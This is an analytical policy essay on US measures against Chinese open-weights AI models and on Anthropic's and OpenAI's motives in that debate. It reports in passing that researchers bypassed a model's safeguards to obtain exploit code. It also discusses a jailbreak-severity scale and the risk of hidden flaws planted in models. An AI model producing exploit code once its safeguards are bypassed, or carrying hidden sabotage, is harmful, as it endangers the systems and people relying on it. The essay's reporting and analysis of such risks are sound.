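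Tighter chip controls would slow the companies that make the strongest open-weights models, but by the rough estimate given earlier, the existing controls have gained the US only three or four months. Airbnb's assistant would work just as well with a model four months older. The controls don't restrict American developers of open-weights models and might leave more chips for them. Masnick conceded that they aren't aimed at a business model. Chip controls are also easier to enforce than a rule on models because, as Mishcon de Reya noted, chips are scarce and physically traceable, while anyone can copy software at almost no cost.

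**Distillation.** Masnick's strongest objection was that safety testing would catch a dangerous model however it was made, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. The objection depends on testing Chinese models, and the US can't make Chinese developers submit to tests. Delaying the spread of dangerous abilities also has some value even if nobody can prevent that spread. Nor does the objection address the danger Amodei put first, a Chinese lead in military AI, which American safety tests would not prevent.

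The critics have a better case on how the government might punish distillation. Amodei's stated position and the industry letter both support targeted legal measures against it. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that week that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table," according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Sanctions that forbade Americans to deal with Alibaba or Moonshot could effectively ban their models. Amodei asked only for "policy interventions to deter this behavior," which could mean prosecuting fraud or shutting a company out of the American market. Until Anthropic says which penalties it wants, the critics' suspicion is reasonable.

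Masnick warned that compulsory testing can become an expensive routine that only the largest companies can afford. This is a real risk because testing is a fixed cost. If a full set of tests cost $2 million, it would take up 0.02% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $20 million.

Amodei's exemption for less capable models addresses much of this, and Mishcon de Reya thought it the right structure, provided that AI developers do not set the threshold alone. But the threshold is hard to set because AI improves so quickly. Open-weights models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If the government fixes the threshold at the level of today's best closed models, the leading open-weights models will reach it within about half a year, and many cheaper ones will reach it later. If the threshold rises as the best models improve,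 small developers stay exempt, but so do models that would have counted as dangerous a year earlier.

The same tests would also be harder for open-weights models to pass. A closed model can pass because its safeguards block dangerous requests, but users can remove an open-weights model's safeguards, so an accurate test has to measure what the model can do without them. Above some level of ability, no developer could pass the tests and still publish its model's weights. In practice this would ban the most capable open-weights models, as the critics fear, though the reason would be a danger the tests had found. Anthropic would also no longer have to compete with those models, or at least the American ones.

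The US can't stop Moonshot from publishing untested weights in Beijing. It could forbid American companies to use them, but Amodei had just said that such a ban wouldn't address the danger. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought this was possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-designed biological weapons. Without a global agreement, a US testing law would apply to American developers of open-weights models but not to their strongest Chinese competitors. The US government can still test Chinese models itself, as CAISI did with K3 within a week of its release, but it can't make their developers delay publication because of the results.

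The critics are mostly wrong about chips and half right about distillation. Whether they are right about testing depends on a threshold that nobody has yet written down.

### What each kind of restriction could reach

A government can restrict Chinese models in several ways, which differ most in how they affect weights that people already have.

| Restriction | What it does | Copies already downloaded |
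|---|---|---|
| Entity listing | Requires a licence to send the developer controlled US goods or technology | No direct effect |
| Security warning | Advises companies against using the model | Stay in use unless their owners choose to remove them |
| Procurement ban | Keeps the model out of government systems, and perhaps contractors' work | The government can order their removal there |
| Liability for hosts | Makes whoever runs the model pay for breaches | Applies as long as a company runs one |
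| Ban on use by US firms | Makes using the model illegal for American companies | Covers them, but inspectors may not find them |

The Entity List restricts what can be exported to a listed developer, and downloading a published file sends the developer nothing. Axios therefore overstated the rule when it said a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Zhipu is on the list and still publishes its weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weights model yet for cyberattacks. A listing would mostly work by deterring cautious American companies. A large bank or cloud provider might drop a listed developer's model on its lawyers' advice, while a start-up kept using it.

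A security warning also works by making companies cautious, but the government can specify which model has which weakness and for what work it matters, and let companies decide for themselves. Large companies with compliance departments follow such warnings more readily than small ones, so the commercial effect would be uneven. The large companies are also the customers that American developers most want.

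Liability for hidden flaws could have nearly the same effect as a ban. Nobody can guarantee that a model has none, so cloud companies would have to accept unlimited risk for a modest hosting fee, and most would probably stop offering Chinese models. Companies that run models on their own servers might take the risk for unimportant work. If the rule covered only Chinese models, it would give American models an advantage even where they had the same flaws.

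Enforcing an outright ban on use would be nearly impossible because people can download the weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. A company can also modify a model and rename it. Anysphere built its Composer 2 programming model on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the base model. A ban would have to define how much a company must change a Chinese model before it no longer counts as Chinese.

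Large companies would still obey a ban. Airbnb, for example, would not risk prosecution to save money on customer service. A ban would therefore reach the businesses that a sabotaged model could harm, and American developers could gain those same businesses as customers.

### The House investigation

Two House committees had begun examining this question before K3 appeared. On 29 April 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, announced a joint investigation into the risks of Chinese models. They first wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, and added DoorDash in July. An aide told CNBC that they were also asking whether the US had an adequate strategy for its own open-weights models.

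The committees published their findings on 20 November. They used documents and briefings from the three companies, classified briefings, public research, the September advisory on distillation, and closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. They also consulted frontier AI developers, whom the chairmen did not name in their foreword. Developers that compete with Chinese models are an obvious source of evidence on distillation, but they have an interest in how the committees describe the danger. The evidence on adoption is stronger because it came from customers with no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on China.

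The chairmen compared Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen saw the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI, and argued that models would be harder to remove because people can copy, adapt and rename them.

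The comparison fits how these products spread, but it fits less well once they are in use. A phone network needs spare parts, repairs and software updates from its supplier, so a hostile supplier keeps some influence over it. A downloaded model needs none of these, and the committees themselves accepted that running models in the US substantially reduces the risk of user data going to China. DoorDash's estimates suggest that a model is also easier to replace than network equipment, though a company first has to know that it is using a Chinese one.

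Dependence on future versions is a more serious worry. The committees noted that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. An American company could keep the version it had, but an old model loses much of its value within a year. The solution is a good alternative, since a ban would end access to new versions even sooner than Beijing might.

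That may be why the chairmen made building an American alternative the first of their 12 recommendations. Smalley lists an American open-weights initiative, a standard for where models come from and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The committees also proposed an "AI bill of materials," a list of the models inside a product, from which Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot. Their recommended bans cover federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, so they would not apply to Airbnb's assistant.

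These proposals are better suited to the dangers than a general ban, because they restrict Chinese models where a hidden flaw could do the most harm. They also don't consistently favour Anthropic and OpenAI. Limits on contractors would bring both companies some customers, but a strong American open-weights model would compete with their closed models everywhere and would benefit Nvidia and the start-ups.

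### What had become law by December 2026

In early December 2026, an American company could still legally build its products on Kimi or Qwen. The bans in force covered only DeepSeek, and only on government systems at the Pentagon and federal civilian agencies. The committees' wider limits on Chinese models were still recommendations.

The administration had backed away from restricting open-weights models in general. In the week of the industry letter, Kratsios defended open models and ordinary distillation but condemned large-scale covert copying. In early August, the White House agreed on a framework under which American developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework does not restrict open models after their release, and that officials were still negotiating separately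 over Chinese models.

Congress had moved towards promoting American models instead. On 1 September a House subcommittee voted to send Rep. Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act (2026) to the full committee. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to support American open models, partly by identifying what stops companies from adopting them. It would also publicise the risks of Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That makes it a milder version of the advisory that officials had dropped in 2025.

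The compulsory testing that Amodei wanted had not become law either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor as of 17 September. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Instead, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. The accord puts no obligation on Moonshot or Alibaba.

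## What the proposers give up, how consistent they are, and who else agrees

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want restrictions on Chinese competitors for national security. A cynical company would say the same, so it is more informative to look at what they have given up for their positions, whether they held to them when their interests changed, and whether people with no commercial stake agree.

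### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic gave up some customers. It already refused to sell to companies based in China, but their foreign subsidiaries could still buy access to Claude. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced that it would also refuse any organisation controlled from China or another country where it does not sell. That includes any business majority-owned by companies from those countries, wherever it operates.

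Anthropic has given two figures for the lost revenue. An executive told the *Financial Times* that it would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars," according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). In a February 2026 statement, Amodei put it at several hundred million and said the company had acted against its short-term interest (Anthropic, 2026).

Before Anthropic barred Chinese-owned entities, companies based in China already had no access to its commercial services, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) pointed out. OpenAI's products weren't available there either. The new restriction meant Anthropic gave up only sales to Chinese-owned businesses elsewhere, so Semafor overstated the change when it called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China.

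The loss soon became small relative to Anthropic's fast-growing revenue. The Weiss Ratings investor newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* put that revenue at an annual rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July 2026. A loss of $300 million a year is about 3% of the first figure and 0.5% of the second. But the customers Anthropic turned away would probably have spent more over time too. If their spending had grown as fast as Anthropic's total revenue, the company would have been giving up about $2.2 billion a year by July 2026.

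The net loss may have been smaller than the lost sales. That April, Anthropic had told the Commerce Department that American developers were short of compute. A company short of compute can use the capacity it stops selling to one customer to serve another.

The restriction also protected Anthropic's business. The company's main reason was that Chinese law could force these customers to share data or help the intelligence services. But it also gave an ordinary commercial reason, that they might use distillation to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the US and allied countries.

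Even so, Anthropic could have lobbied for chip controls and kept these customers. Giving them up is moderately good evidence that its leaders believe what they say about Chinese access to AI. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had less to gain from restrictions. On revenue of $65 billion, a 1% price increase made possible by weaker competition would bring in another $650 million a year.

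### Quarrelling with a supplier

Anthropic's position on chips has also put it in conflict with Nvidia, which sells it chips. When the two companies clashed over smuggling in May 2025, Anthropic replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). That August, Nvidia told Fortune (2025) that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe.

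As a supplier of scarce chips, Nvidia could do Anthropic a lot of harm, but their dispute over China did not stop them from doing business. In a November 2025 deal, Nvidia agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to taking up to a gigawatt of computing capacity from Nvidia, according to The Star's *Nvidia’s Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026). Two months later, Amodei criticized Nvidia's planned H200 sales to China, comparing them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Huang said in March 2026 that the investment would probably be Nvidia's last in Anthropic, but no public evidence connects this to the dispute over China.

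In September 2026 Anthropic also left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large trade association in Washington. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that ITI had asked Congress to remove the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act from the annual defence bill, and that Anthropic supported all three bills. By leaving, Anthropic lost an ally on other issues, though the loss is modest.

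Anthropic has therefore risked more in its dispute with Nvidia than it is known to have lost. It took the risk knowingly, but it could also count on Nvidia wanting its business and on buying computing power from Amazon and Google, which design their own chips.

### Export controls on Anthropic's own models

In June 2026 the government used its export control powers on Anthropic itself. On 9 June the company had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

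According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government has not published the letter, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity.

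Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding.

The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese developer.

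On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research.

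Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, had pointed out that investors now knew the government could shut down the company's products. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

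The government imposed this burden, so it is little evidence of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic's response is better evidence. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts." A company that favored government controls only on others might have denied that the government should have this power at all.

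Nvidia could make a similar complaint. Commerce has regularly sent private letters of this kind to companies that export chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters usually dealt with particular customers, while the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world, which Just Security called unprecedented. Anthropic can therefore object to its own letter and still support chip controls, but if it believes in open procedures, it should want them for chipmakers too.

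Just Security also reported speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier that year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. That refusal shows that Anthropic will anger a major customer over a principle, though not the one behind chip controls. The government also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

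The order also hurt American developers' reputation abroad. French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models from companies if "overnight, you can just flip the switch," according to DW. American officials give much the same reason for not depending on China. Foreign customers who want a model that no government can switch off have good reason to download an open-weights one, and the strongest of those are Chinese.

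### OpenAI's request for fewer rules at home

OpenAI's March 2025 submission, which proposed excluding some Chinese models from friendly countries' data centres, began with a request for relief from American state laws. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year. It argued that such laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones.

OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary" federal arrangement. Companies that joined would tell the government about their models' abilities and risks. In return, they would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. OpenAI's example of such rules was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

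OpenAI wanted voluntary commitments for American developers and bans on some of their Chinese competitors. It complained that DeepSeek's models helped criminals too readily, but it also asked for American developers to be exempt from state laws that might have penalised weak safeguards.

This combination has a reasonable defence. A company that a hostile government can give orders to poses a danger that an American company doesn't, and 50 different sets of state rules would be clumsy. OpenAI was also right that states would struggle to enforce their laws in Hangzhou. But a single compulsory federal law would solve the problem of 50 sets of rules just as well as a voluntary scheme, and OpenAI asked for the option that would bind it least. Its fears about DeepSeek may still have been sincere, but its request shows that it was much readier to accept restrictions on others than on itself.

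### OpenAI's signature on the open-weights letter

OpenAI seemed to change its position when it signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, within days of Nvidia publishing it. When the letter first appeared, Fortune (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had signed it and that both had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models.

But OpenAI had already written in March 2025 that choosing between open and closed models was "a false choice" and that the country needed both. It wanted developers abroad to have open models so that they would build on American technology. It objected to Chinese models, which the 2026 letter doesn't mention, so the two documents don't contradict each other.

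OpenAI had no recent open-weights model in March 2025, but it released gpt-oss later that year, so by 2026 a general restriction on open weights would have affected its own product too. OpenAI's wording is vague enough that the consistency test can't show whether its principle is consistent or merely convenient.

OpenAI's record on chips is harder to reconcile. In March 2025 it suggested extending the controls to more chips and to the parts used to make them. In September 2026 it belonged to ITI when the association lobbied against the three chip bills in a letter that called its position a "broad consensus" of its members. Two months later OpenAI called on Congress to strengthen export controls. A trade association doesn't speak for every member on every issue, and OpenAI may have wanted different controls from those in the bills, but Anthropic left ITI over the letter.

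### Anthropic's record on chips and safety tests

Anthropic's position on selling chips to China has barely changed. It opposed sales of the H20 in January 2025 and of the H200 a year later, and in September 2026 it supported the three bills. During that time Nvidia became an investor in Anthropic, and the administration, whose goodwill Anthropic needed, came to favour the sales. Anthropic kept opposing them even as doing so became less in its interest, which counts in its favour.

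But Chinese models took much more business in 2026 than in 2025, so slowing their developers became more valuable to Anthropic. It might therefore have kept its position whether its motives were sincere or purely commercial.

Anthropic's reasons for changing its mind about data centres in third countries are harder to judge. By the time the company supported promoting American AI hardware abroad, the administration had abandoned the diffusion rule and wanted to export more. The change may have been a sensible adjustment to what was politically possible, but it also suited a company with more products to sell abroad.

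Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI was in 2025 to accept rules that bind it. Amodei called for compulsory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models less than four weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale, when the company knew the consequences of having a model blocked. In its June post, Anthropic had offered a voluntary industry standard but also wrote that the eventual rules should become law and be "applied equally across frontier model developers."

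Rules that apply equally to all developers can still burden some more than others, and much depends on who writes them. Anthropic is drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. These are sensible criteria for a hosted model, but an open-weights model would do badly on the last two because methods for removing its safeguards are cheap and widely known. If the scale became law, it would suit the companies that drafted it better than those that publish weights.

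### The GAIN AI Act

The clearest mixture of security and commercial interest is in a 2025 bill that Anthropic supported, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. It covered exports of advanced chips to about two dozen countries, including China. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) explains that, under the Senate version, a chipmaker seeking an export licence would have had to certify three things:

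- it had given public notice of the sale and offered American buyers the chips first;
- it had no backlog of American orders for them;
- it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause a backlog in the following 12 months.

The bill makes sense as a way to secure chips for American buyers, but it is odd as a security measure. If Chinese access to a chip is dangerous, it is dangerous whether or not an American company also wants the chip. Yet the bill would have worked almost like a ban during a shortage and done little when chips were plentiful.

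Those buyers were among the bill's main supporters. Microsoft backed it publicly, Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that it did too, and Meta and Google took no position, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. investingLive (2025) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favoured a clause that would have let "trusted entities" export chips without a licence. This would have helped cloud companies equip their own data centres abroad.

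Amazon and Microsoft were asking Congress to solve a chip shortage that they did not yet seem to have, though they may have wanted to guard against a later one. Brookings quotes Microsoft's finance chief, who told investors in October 2025 that the company had been short of space and power, not really of chips. Amazon's chief executive told investors that power might be the bottleneck, and that it might shift to chips "at some point." Anthropic's support was more consistent, since it had complained of a chip shortage that April.

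Nvidia opposed the bill and told Tom's Hardware that its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" (*'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill*, 2025). Nvidia would have lost sales, and public notice of pending deals would have weakened its bargaining position. Its claim had some support from Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had said in July 2025 that he saw no shortage.

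David Sacks urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. The Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators reportedly left it out of the final version. Tom's Hardware wrote that the omission could count as a big lobbying win for Nvidia, whose chief executive had met President Trump and members of Congress that week.

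The January 2026 policy on H200 sales allowed more chips to go to China, but it also protected American orders, which gave American buyers much of what they had wanted from the GAIN AI Act.

### Who stands to gain from each position

| Party | Position | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For chip controls and the GAIN AI Act | Slower Chinese competitors, more chips at home |
| Amazon and Microsoft | For the GAIN AI Act | First call on scarce chips |
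| Nvidia and AMD | Against the chip bills | Sales to China |
| Little Tech Association | Against a broad ban on Chinese models | Members' access to cheap models |
| Heritage Action and American Compass | For the 2026 chip bills | No chips or models to sell |
| Brookings' commentary | Against the GAIN AI Act | Amazon and Microsoft, which backed the act, are donors |

Almost every company in the dispute took the side that suited its business, so it is hard to learn much from how many companies support a measure. ITI said its position had "widespread support" across the technology sector, but a sector that sells chips and cloud services worldwide would be expected to oppose export limits.

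Companies put effort into these positions. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the three chip measures, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Spending totals would add little evidence of that effort, because federal lobbying reports list a company's total spending for the quarter and the bills it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each bill.

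### Officials and researchers with nothing to sell

Elected officials from both parties support tighter chip controls. Republican senator Jim Banks led the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and then got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren warned that Nvidia's pursuit of profit could override national security. Axios reported that all three 2026 bills had left the House Foreign Affairs Committee with substantial bipartisan support.

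Officials who opposed tight export controls did not sell chips either. Sacks argued that American technology should have as large a share of the world market as possible, because countries that could not get it would run DeepSeek's models on Huawei's chips.

However, politicians respond to more than evidence. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) connected the bills' improved prospects in November to spying allegations involving Nvidia. Even if true, those allegations would not show whether controls slow Chinese AI.

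Outside analysts were mostly critical of the GAIN AI Act. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called it protectionism because it would also have restricted older chips that he thought posed no threat. He also feared that licensing paperwork would slow deliveries to American customers. The Brookings commentary argued that the bill would push buyers towards foreign chipmakers. This criticism is more credible because it went against the interests of two Brookings donors.

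The bill also had support outside the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, organised a letter urging Congress to keep it. But the signatories argued largely on commercial grounds, asking that American firms, universities and start-ups not be left "at the back of the line."

Researchers give Anthropic better support on its factual claim that China is short of computing power. Estimates by Epoch AI, the Institute for Progress and McGuire all agree with it. This supports the premise of chip controls but doesn't settle whether the controls are wise.

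The outside support for the claims about distillation is less independent than it looks, because the federal agencies may have drawn on the American developers' own records, and the House committees drew partly on the agencies. Several bodies repeating one company's figures add little to the company's own evidence. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are stronger evidence, because its staff ran the models themselves and others can check the results.
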